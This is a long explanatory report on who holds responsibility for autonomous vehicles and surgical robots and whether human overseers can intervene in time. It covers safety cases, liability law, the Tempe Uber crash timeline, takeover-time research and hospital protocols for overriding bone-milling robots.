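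Evidence about ordinary driving is harder to assemble, because the shuttle meets so many different situations. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) shows how to organise the assessment around a database of traffic scenarios. The argument is also harder to make if a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because nobody can yet explain the whole of such a model the way an engineer can explain why a timer will trip. Japan has told the UN group that it is hard to see how such a model makes decisions and to find the root cause of an accident.

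### What regulators ask to see

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It lists subjects that a company should either address in its safety case or justify leaving out, including maintenance, foreseeable misuse and the people around the machine. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test. A company can use it to find gaps, but a safety case that covers every subject can still contain weak arguments.

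Under the UN texts, the authority audits the safety management system, assesses the test environments and reviews the safety case. It may also run confirmatory tests. According to a British paper from September 2026, some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. A manufacturer should agree early with its authority on what evidence will be accepted where the two do not match.

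HORIBA MIRA's list is a practical starting point for an operator. It includes a description of the vehicles and their use, the safety analysis, the test results, evidence of a working safety management system, and the argument that connects them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* adds subjects that matter after launch, such as field monitoring, repair and crash handling.

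The United States has no federal review of safety cases before deployment. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments, due by July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety management and safety cases. Consumer Reports wants independent evaluation of the cases, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that no government has the expertise to review them in the depth the UN text envisages, and that review would delay useful technology. It would accept an internal reviewer who is organisationally separate from the team that wrote the case.

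An internal reviewer is better than none, and may be all that a small operator can afford. The reviewer should report to the accountable executive and have no stake in the launch date. Even then, the reviewer is not fully independent, because the manufacturer pays their salary. Regulators that lack expertise have more reason to develop or hire it than to leave the decision with the manufacturer.

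### Who answers in law

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility among three parties. The authorised self-driving entity is the company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that answers for how the vehicle drives. The licensed operator deals with problems such as breakdowns on journeys where nobody on board is in charge. The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control but is not driving. While the automated feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally not guilty of an offence for how the vehicle drives.

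Once the Act is fully in force, the regulator will be able to fine the entity or the operator and suspend its authorisation or licence. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, and individual managers may face prosecution too. An injured person claims first from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Germany's 2021 law requires driverless vehicles to have a human technical supervisor, usually in a control room, who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its proposed manoeuvres. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle's keeper, typically the operating company, must ensure that someone does this job, and is liable for injuries regardless of fault. The supervisor is liable only for personal fault but has no immunity like that of the British user-in-charge. In France, DGITM (2024), a directorate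 of the transport ministry, distinguishes the operator who carries out remote interventions from a supervisor who checks that staff follow the procedures. A company that works in all three countries therefore cannot use the same job description for all its control-room staff.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company supplies the automated driving system (ADS) and another makes the vehicle. British officials have considered letting authorities approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeated assessments of the same system. Their paper, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists drawbacks including unclear legal responsibility and the risk that one company withholds information from the other. A contract between the two companies should settle who investigates a fault and who must hand over data.

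Surgery has no comparable statute, so the ordinary law of negligence and product liability applies. In England, an NHS trust is liable for damages if a surgeon it employs negligently harms a patient, and the surgeon is accountable to the General Medical Council for professional conduct. Many American surgeons are not employed by the hospitals where they operate, so a patient may have to make separate claims against the surgeon and the hospital.

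The hospital has duties of its own, such as maintaining the robot and deciding which surgeons may use it. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the maker of the da Vinci robot had to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon. A new EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It will help some patients claim from a manufacturer, but it does not settle what a surgeon should have done in the seconds before an autonomous robot made a bad cut.

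### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors.

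The Uber crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits the argument. A test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber. Yet the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. The company had no formal safety plan and had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

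The Board found, however, that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. Elish explains why the blame stopped with her, but does not show that she deserved none. An organisation that excused every operator would lose a safeguard it relies on.

For most of a journey, the British immunity protects the user from the misplaced blame that Elish describes. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the police must take the matter up with the authorised self-driving entity, and the person in the seat, called the user-in-charge, has committed no driving offence. The immunity is weakest at the handover. When the car issues a transition demand (a request to take over), the user-in-charge has a set time to respond and can be liable for the driving after that. The Act requires the car to allow enough time and to cope safely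 if nobody responds. If regulators accept too short a period, the user will again take the blame for a situation that the car created.

The immunity also does not cover a safety driver in a British trial, doing the job that Vasquez did, because the law treats that person as the driver. It does not cover someone using ordinary driver assistance, however well the system steers, or control-room staff. Control-room staff will rarely count as drivers, but a prosecutor could still consider other offences, and their employer could still dismiss them.

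An organisation can limit the problem by checking that each person on its list of decisions has the time, information and authority to carry out what the list assigns them. From August 2028, the EU AI Act will require hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk surgical robots to people with competence, training and authority. If one controller watches twelve shuttles and needs a manager's permission to stop any of them, the company should change the job before naming the controller as responsible.

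### Who may stop and who may restart

Stopping should be easy and restarting hard, because an unnecessary stop usually costs less than an unsafe restart. One workable division is:

| Decision | Driverless shuttle | Surgical robot | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one machine | Any passenger or controller | Anyone in the theatre; the surgeon decides how to withdraw the instruments | The pilot or flight supervisor, by landing it or sending it home |
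| Stop the fleet | Duty manager | Senior doctor on call | Duty manager |
| Restart one machine | Trained controller, once the cause is clear | Surgeon, after checking the patient and the robot | Maintenance staff and pilot together |
| Restart the fleet | Accountable executive, on the safety manager's written advice | Medical director, on the advice of the hospital's engineers | Accountable executive, on the safety manager's written advice |

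Nobody should need proof to stop a machine or be penalised for a mistaken stop made in good faith. The duty manager needs written triggers for stopping the fleet, such as the same unexplained fault in two vehicles, and the power to act on them without executive approval. Neither the sales department nor a customer should be able to reverse the decision.

The accountable executive has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to approve a restart, because he or she also answers for the company's income. The safety manager should therefore give advice in writing, and an executive who overrules it should have to explain why to the board.

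UN rules leave companies to decide much of how they assign responsibility internally. No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. A British paper of October 2026 describes remote termination as disabling the automated features until someone rescinds the order. Another British paper leaves open which duties follow a mitigated risk condition, including whether the system should deactivate its features.

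A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed why movement after a stop needs its own rule. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Under the draft Global Technical Regulation, a vehicle would have to stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that in parts of the United States such an agent may take a long time to arrive. The operator could then let a trained controller release the vehicle, but only after the controller confirms by camera or phone that nobody is underneath or touching it.

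Stopping a whole fleet can also cause harm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets while they waited for remote staff to answer a surge of requests. A fleet stop should therefore normally let each vehicle finish its manoeuvre and reach a safe place. An immediate halt should be reserved for faults that make further driving dangerous. The duty manager's screen should have a separate button for each type of stop.

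## Checking that a person can intervene in time

A stop button is useful only if someone can press it before the harm happens. Before an organisation makes anyone responsible for overriding a machine, it should compare the time that person needs with the time the hazard allows:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + system delay < time to harm

Even a skilled and careful person will be too late if their response time plus the system delay is longer than the time available to prevent harm. Both the time needed and the time available are counted from when the hazard begins or, if the machine asks for help, from when it asks. System delay is the time the equipment adds, such as the time video takes to cross a network or brakes take to slow a vehicle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's response into stages,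 including getting hands and feet back on the controls, which is easy to forget.

### Three worked examples

The times below, in seconds, are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. An organisation would have to measure its own.

| | Surgeon watching a cutting tool | Driver asked to take over | Remote operator of a delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Understanding | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
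| Deciding | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Acting | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| System delay | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1.3 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Time to harm | 0.8 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Result | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The surgeon's tool moves at 5 mm per second and leaves its planned path 4 mm from a nerve, so it reaches the nerve in 0.8 seconds. It travels 6.5 mm before the surgeon stops it, which is too late to keep it from reaching the nerve. Agler's list includes this risk.

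The driver's car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and signals for help 240 metres, or 8 seconds, before a closed lane. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 metres, which the car would cover in 2.5 seconds at its original speed. Those 2.5 seconds count as system delay, and the driver stops with half a second to spare.

A pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a delivery vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, so the brakes must be applied within 2 seconds. Someone on board who reacts in 1.7 seconds would stop in time. A remote operator with the same reactions would take 2.2 seconds, because the network adds 0.3 seconds to deliver the picture and 0.2 seconds to return the command, and the vehicle would hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. That is much better than 36 km/h, so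 the operator is still worth having, but the company cannot claim in its safety case that the operator prevents this collision.

This assumes the remote operator is already looking at the right screen. If the operator is busy with another vehicle, noticing alone could take the full three seconds.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control from a car that had been driving itself while their hands and feet were off the controls. The studies had 4,556 participants and gave 520 average takeover times, each for one group in one situation. Each time ran from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

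Using 2.72 seconds as the time budget would be a mistake. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% above the median, which suggests a tail of slow responses. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from those outliers. Response times also tended to vary more in situations where the average driver was slower, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. A carmaker therefore has to plan for slow drivers and measure in its own tests how long they take.

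Drivers who had been holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer to respond on average. In the worked example, that delay turns a half-second margin into a shortfall of about 0.8 seconds, and the car reaches the closed lane at about 60 km/h. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, although only a few studies compared them. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

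Participants were also one second faster the second time they took over. The owner of a reliable car may go months between requests to take over, so the first attempt in an experiment probably better predicts how quickly drivers will respond on the road.

Some of the longest takeover times come from drivers who were in no hurry. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, people took 19.8 seconds on average. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, so a slow takeover is weak evidence that the driver could not have gone faster. Extra time can still be worth giving, because an earlier review of eleven studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, linked longer time budgets with better takeovers. That review judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, considered 10 seconds adequate, which is 2 seconds more than the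 8 that the driver in the example has.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, warns that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites non-critical takeovers that took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and supports reporting the full distribution because of this range.

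It also notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe. A driver could take the wheel within two seconds and still swerve into a lorry. The meta-analysis measured only how quickly drivers took over, so a company that relies on it still has to check what its drivers do once they have control.

### Why watching is harder than doing

The takeover experiments mostly tested people who got a clear signal. But in supervisory control, a person often has to notice without a signal that a machine which is usually right has gone wrong.

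In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is a poor use of people. Designers automate what they can, she argued, and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs, with skills that have faded through lack of use. The operator needs more skill than before, because something is usually wrong by then.

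Bainbridge added that a person who has been controlling a process knows its recent history and what it is likely to do next. Operators at manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to gain this knowledge. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. A surgeon who looks up when an alarm sounds may see where the robot's tool is without knowing how the tissue has moved over the past minute.

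Bainbridge cited an experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, in which volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for much longer than that when very little happens. Her conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment, since the volunteers still caught most of the double steps, but a safety driver who misses a quarter of the hazards is still a poor safeguard.

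Bainbridge's remedy was an automatic alarm, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted failures of automatic systems to be obvious, which would shorten the first term of the inequality.

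Automation bias affects understanding and deciding, even when the person is paying attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's score anchored on it, and their decisions became no more accurate. Showing a person a machine's recommendation can therefore leave an organisation without two independent opinions.

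Research supports the UN's warning that drivers supervise a system less as it improves. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reviewed research on complacency in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, which found that people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed. A company that improves its software may therefore need to retest its supervisors, because their earlier results came from a system that failed more often.

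There is still a case for keeping people involved. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, objects to treating variation in human performance only as a liability, and argues that few of the usual safety measures would work without that variation. A surgeon may stop a robot because the tissue looks odd, before any sensor reading crosses a threshold. An organisation can value that ability without assuming in its safety case that the surgeon will use it within 0.8 seconds.

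### The Tempe crash, second by second

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 had a safety driver because the company expected its software to make mistakes. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
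| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

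Uber suppressed braking for that one second because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and the car gave no alert during that time. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the impact. The company was therefore relying on the driver in the most dangerous situations.

A driver who waited for the alert had 0.2 seconds, less than a tenth of Zhang and colleagues' average. An attentive driver had longer, because the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in clear view under the streetlights, and could have stopped if the driver had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The NTSB estimated that the time available to see her and begin responding was 2 to 4 seconds. A driver could fulfil the duty to override only by continuing to watch the road, on a route that this driver had already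 completed 73 times in autonomous mode.

The operator was streaming a television show. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, including 23 glances in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That seems too generous as a full explanation, since she chose to start the show and the report itself describes an earlier glance of 26.5 seconds as deliberate. Complacency does help explain why she thought she could look away from the road without consequences.

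Uber could have found out from the camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. It had good reason to check more often, since infrequent checks had caught so many. Instead, during that period it cut the crew from two people to one, removing someone who might have noticed both the phone and the pedestrian.

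The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked. Even so, the car's existing automatic braking would have been a better backup than a person nobody was checking.

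### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

Many laws treat human oversight as a safeguard without any check that people can provide it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents covering algorithms such as the risk scores judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant. He concluded from the research that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies prescribe. He argued that the policies also cause harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers blame junior staff.

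In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that a person and a machine working together can fail in ways that neither would alone. They say lawmakers who see a weakness in an algorithm tend to add a person, assuming that human strengths will cancel out the machine's weaknesses. The professors want lawmakers to decide what the person's role is and to regulate the person and machine together.

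Green's evidence does not transfer directly to robots and cars. A judge may have hours to consider an algorithm's score but never learn whether it was wrong, while a surgeon can see a bad cut as it happens but may have less than a second to prevent it. Green's proposed remedy transfers better. It would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A hospital or taxi company could produce such evidence by running timed trials with its own staff.

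Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that organisations have to design oversight. The person must get the right information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that will work in the circumstances. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists similar conditions, taken from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access (knowing what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The Tempe driver had a steering wheel and a clear view of the road, so she had causal power and epistemic access, at least when she looked up. The remote operator in the worked example has the right intentions but too little causal power, because the network delays their commands by half a second.

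Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template is useful for finding gaps in oversight, but the researchers did not measure whether overseers caught more errors as a result, so there is not yet proof that designed oversight works. They also accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for some complex AI systems, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

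Both sides could therefore agree that an oversight duty needs supporting evidence, but they differ on what to assume until that evidence exists. Green's scepticism is the safer starting point for a machine that can kill someone within seconds, so the organisation should have to show that the person can intervene in time.

### When the test fails

Slowing the machine is often the simplest fix. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of a system's decisions to match what people can supervise. In the worked examples, the surgeon could stop the tool in time if it moved at less than about 3 mm per second. Cutting the delivery vehicle's speed from 36 to 29 km/h would raise the time to harm to 3.75 seconds. It would also reduce the time needed to intervene to 3.0 seconds, because a slower vehicle takes less time to brake. At these lower speeds, the operation would take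 longer and the parcel would arrive later.

The organisation can also narrow the operating conditions. If the robot cuts only where the nearest nerve is at least 10 mm away, the surgeon has two seconds to intervene at the original speed, and can make the closer cuts by hand. Uber used both methods after the Tempe crash, restricting its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It also put the second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. At the old speed, that alert might have come too late, because the driver looked away for only about five seconds before the crash.

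If a machine must wait for approval before each action, the person has no deadline for intervening. This suits a robot that places one stitch at a time, or a stationary vehicle that needs permission to go round an obstacle. It can't work for emergency braking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls prior approval the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when people have too much to approve. If a wound needs 60 stitches and each deserves four seconds' thought, approvals alone take four minutes, and the surgeon will be tempted to hurry. Training should include plans that are known to be wrong, so that the hospital can see whether surgeons reject them. Approval covers only the plan, so if the tissue may move while the needle is going in, the organisation also has to apply the time test to that movement.

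Where harm can follow within a few seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If a cutting tool stops by itself within a tenth of a second of leaving its path, it travels only half a millimetre further, and the surgeon then has time to decide what to do. But stopping is not always safe. A drone cannot switch off its motors over a street, and if a robot freezes while holding a bleeding vessel, someone may need to take over at once. For failures that develop a little more slowly, Bainbridge thought manual responses could give operators more time, provided they practised them often on a realistic simulator. She advised against building a system if its failures would be too fast for manual responses, no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, and hospitals and fleet operators should not buy such a system.

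## What surgeons and hospitals must do

With most surgical robots, the surgeon controls every movement, so overriding the robot takes little more than stopping one's own hands. A few robots cut, drill or place needles by themselves. A hospital that uses one must make sure the surgeon can stop it in time and finish the operation by hand. Regulators leave most of the details to the hospital.

### Robots in use today

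Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, identified 49 surgical robots with FDA clearances between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. Their scale has no Level 0, so a robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements counts as Level 1. The seven robots above that level do very different jobs:

| Robot | Level | What it does by itself |
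|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera during keyhole surgery |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes set movements that help steer instruments through blood vessels |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map |
| TMINI | 2 | Compensates for the surgeon's hand movements in a handheld knee tool |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide |
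| TSolution One | 3 | Plans a hip or knee replacement and mills the bone |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Tracks hair follicles and harvests them for transplant |

The surgeon decides which automated actions or plans these robots carry out, and then keeps supervisory control.

Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3, had clinical test data. Lee and colleagues also found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that did not appear in the FDA's summary documents. A hospital should ask a maker which functions the FDA reviewed and whether anyone tested them on patients.

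*Surgery 4.0* puts both bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. Lee and colleagues found no Level 4 robots, although they describe the surgeon's job in bone milling the same way, as approving the plan and supervising the cutting. Part of the reason they found none is that they covered only Class II devices, which excludes the lasers. Because experts can place the same robot at different levels, a hospital should base its rules on what the robot does.

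The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Moon Surgical's self-moving camera arrived after Lee and colleagues finished their search. Agler also describes a more modest Covidien product, which marks on the screen where an instrument left the picture and leaves the surgeon to find it. Surgeons using the Ottava robot work from a console. The FDA authorised Ottava in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026).

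Knee surgery is closer to full autonomy. The FDA cleared Monogram's semi-autonomous knee robot in March 2025, and Zimmer Biomet (2025), which bought the company, reports that a clinical study of a fully autonomous version began that July. MedTech Dive reports a planned launch in late 2027 or early 2028. Zimmer Biomet calls this version "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous", which leaves the surgeon's role unclear. A hospital considering the robot needs a more exact description of that role.

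### The Johns Hopkins experiment

Research robots can do more, though under easier conditions. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, July 2025), a study led from Johns Hopkins University, tested a robot on one stage of gallbladder removal, using eight pig organs outside the body. The robot clipped and cut the two tubes attached to the gallbladder, and succeeded on all eight organs without anyone steering it.

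The system in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* runs two AI models on a da Vinci robot, which a surgeon normally controls by hand. Every three seconds, the first model examines recent camera images and writes a short instruction, such as to grab the gallbladder. The second model turns this into about two seconds of arm movement. If the first model detects a mistake, it issues a correction instead, such as to move the right arm further right.

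To train the models, the researchers recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 other pig gallbladders. According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, in some of these a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover. This helped in the tests, including one where the clip applier reached for both tubes at once and a correction redirected it to the right one. *ImitateCholec* makes public what appear to be the same recordings, so other laboratories can build on them.

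Eight successes out of eight are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. The stage has 17 steps, so even if each step worked 99% of the time, about one attempt in six would fail somewhere. The first model chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time, so the robot depended on getting more than one chance to fix an error. In a living patient, it may not get another chance if the first error cuts the wrong tube.

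The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, although the researchers tested the system with red dye in place of blood. People loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. Jacobs writes that a robot has removed a gallbladder autonomously. He probably means this experiment, which did not involve a living patient or a complete removal.

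A person can also correct this robot by speaking to it, which would help if it had started on the wrong tube. But a spoken instruction takes a second or two, so a clinical version would still need a faster way to stop it.

### Overriding a robot that mills bone

When a robot mills the bone by itself in a knee replacement, software first uses a scan to propose the size and position of the implant, and the surgeon approves or changes the plan. This is the surgeon's last chance to change the shape of the cut easily, because the robot will carry out a bad plan as accurately as a good one. The surgeon should write down a preferred implant size before opening the software's proposal, to avoid anchoring on it.

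The surgeon then pins markers to the bones and touches a series of points on the bones with a probe. A camera tracks the markers and the probe, and the software uses the points to match the plan to the real knee, a step called registration.

The plan sets boundaries outside which the cutter is not allowed to run, to protect the ligaments and the artery behind the knee. The software calculates these boundaries from the position of the bone, so it may not detect a ligament that has slipped into the cutting area or a retractor that has moved. The surgeon should therefore watch the soft tissue most closely and leave the robot to stop itself at the boundary, which it can do faster than a person can react.

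The cutter should run only while the surgeon holds down a pedal or button, so that cutting requires the surgeon's continuous consent. Letting go is faster than finding a stop button, and the cutter also stops if the surgeon walks away or collapses. However, a surgeon can hold the control down without paying attention. The room also needs a separate stop button so that a nurse who sees a problem can stop the cutter.

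If someone blocks the camera, the robot loses track of the bone and should stop at once. A loose marker is more dangerous because tracking appears to continue normally. If someone knocks a marker 3 mm out of place, every later cut may be 3 mm out. To catch this, the surgeon touches a known point on the bone with a probe before milling and after any interruption, and checks that the screen shows the probe at that point.

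If a robot stops with its cutter in a patient's knee, the surgeon must be able to release the arm and guide the tool out by hand, even during a power cut, along a path that avoids the artery. A robot that grips soft tissue needs jaws that can be opened by hand, and someone should control any bleeding before opening them.

The last step is conversion to manual surgery. The hospital needs sterile manual instruments that fit the planned implant, and a surgeon who still uses them regularly. Conversion is harder halfway through, because manual cutting guides often rest on bone surfaces that the robot may already have removed. The maker should explain how to convert after each cut, and the surgeon should have practised converting on a model.

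Several international standards deal with these functions:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1 | Electrical medical equipment in general, including unintended movement and emergency stops |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Additional safety and performance requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment |
| IEC 60601-1-8 | Alarms, including how staff tell urgent ones from the rest |
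| IEC 62366-1 | Usability, including tests of whether the intended users can work the controls safely |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management, which puts safe design ahead of protective devices and warnings |

Under IEC 60601-1, an emergency stop must work with a single action and must not create a new hazard. The maker may rely on the stop only if the operator will be close enough and quick enough to prevent harm. A hospital can therefore ask for the measured time from pressing the stop to the cutter coming to rest, and add its own surgeons' reaction times.

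The technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 gives guidance on autonomy. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the report divides a task into four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. With the bone mill, the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it, and both the surgeon and the robot monitor the cutting. Lee and colleagues object that the report focuses on technical measures and neglects how the surgeon and robot work together. The four functions are still a better starting point for a hospital's protocol than a numbered level of autonomy, because the hospital has to specify who performs each one.

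### The FDA's list of risks

In August 2026, Agler listed six risks of autonomy in medical devices: errors that nobody can interrupt in time, automation bias, loss of awareness, direct harm to the patient, failure to adapt to unusual anatomy or changing conditions, and "automation rejection", her term for users distrusting a machine that is right.

A drill that reduces automation bias may increase wrongful rejection of plans, and vice versa. For example, a surgeon who has trained on many deliberately faulty plans may start to change good ones. The hospital should mix good and bad plans in its training and count how often surgeons accept bad plans or change good ones.

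Agler's possible mitigations are human factors testing, which checks how people use the device, along with bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and validation of the algorithm. These are mostly jobs for the manufacturer. One way for a hospital to add its own precautions is:

| Risk | Relevant tests by the maker | The hospital's precaution |
|---|---|---|
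| Error completed before anyone can interrupt | Bench tests of stopping time; human factors tests | Refuse uses that fail the time test |
| Harm to the patient | Animal and clinical studies | Keep a surgeon and instruments ready for conversion |
| Failure to adapt | Validation on varied anatomy | Exclude patients unlike those in the maker's studies |
| Automation bias | Human factors tests with faulty plans | Have the surgeon record a choice before seeing the robot's |
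| Automation rejection | Human factors tests with sound plans | Review why surgeons turn the function off |
| Loss of awareness | Human factors tests during long operations | Give the supervising surgeon no other task |

The FDA is preparing more specific guidance. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page draft from September on what makers should submit, covering subjects such as delay, instrument movement, cybersecurity, labelling and training. Final guidance would not bind makers, but they usually follow it because it describes what reviewers will look for. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists the subject among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. The FDA also scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December to learn from users of autonomous and remotely operated robots (*Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices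 with Autonomous Capabilities*, FDA, 2026).

### Who may use the robot, and who stays in the room

Credentialing is the hospital's check of a surgeon's licence, training and record. The hospital then grants privileges, which are permission to perform particular procedures there. US federal rules require hospitals that take Medicare patients to match surgical privileges to each practitioner's competence and to keep a list of those privileges.

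Hospitals should grant surgeons privileges for a named robot and function rather than a general privilege for "robotic surgery". A surgeon may have performed hundreds of operations from a da Vinci console without ever supervising a robot that cuts by itself. The hospital should also require the surgeon to keep practising the manual version of the operation.

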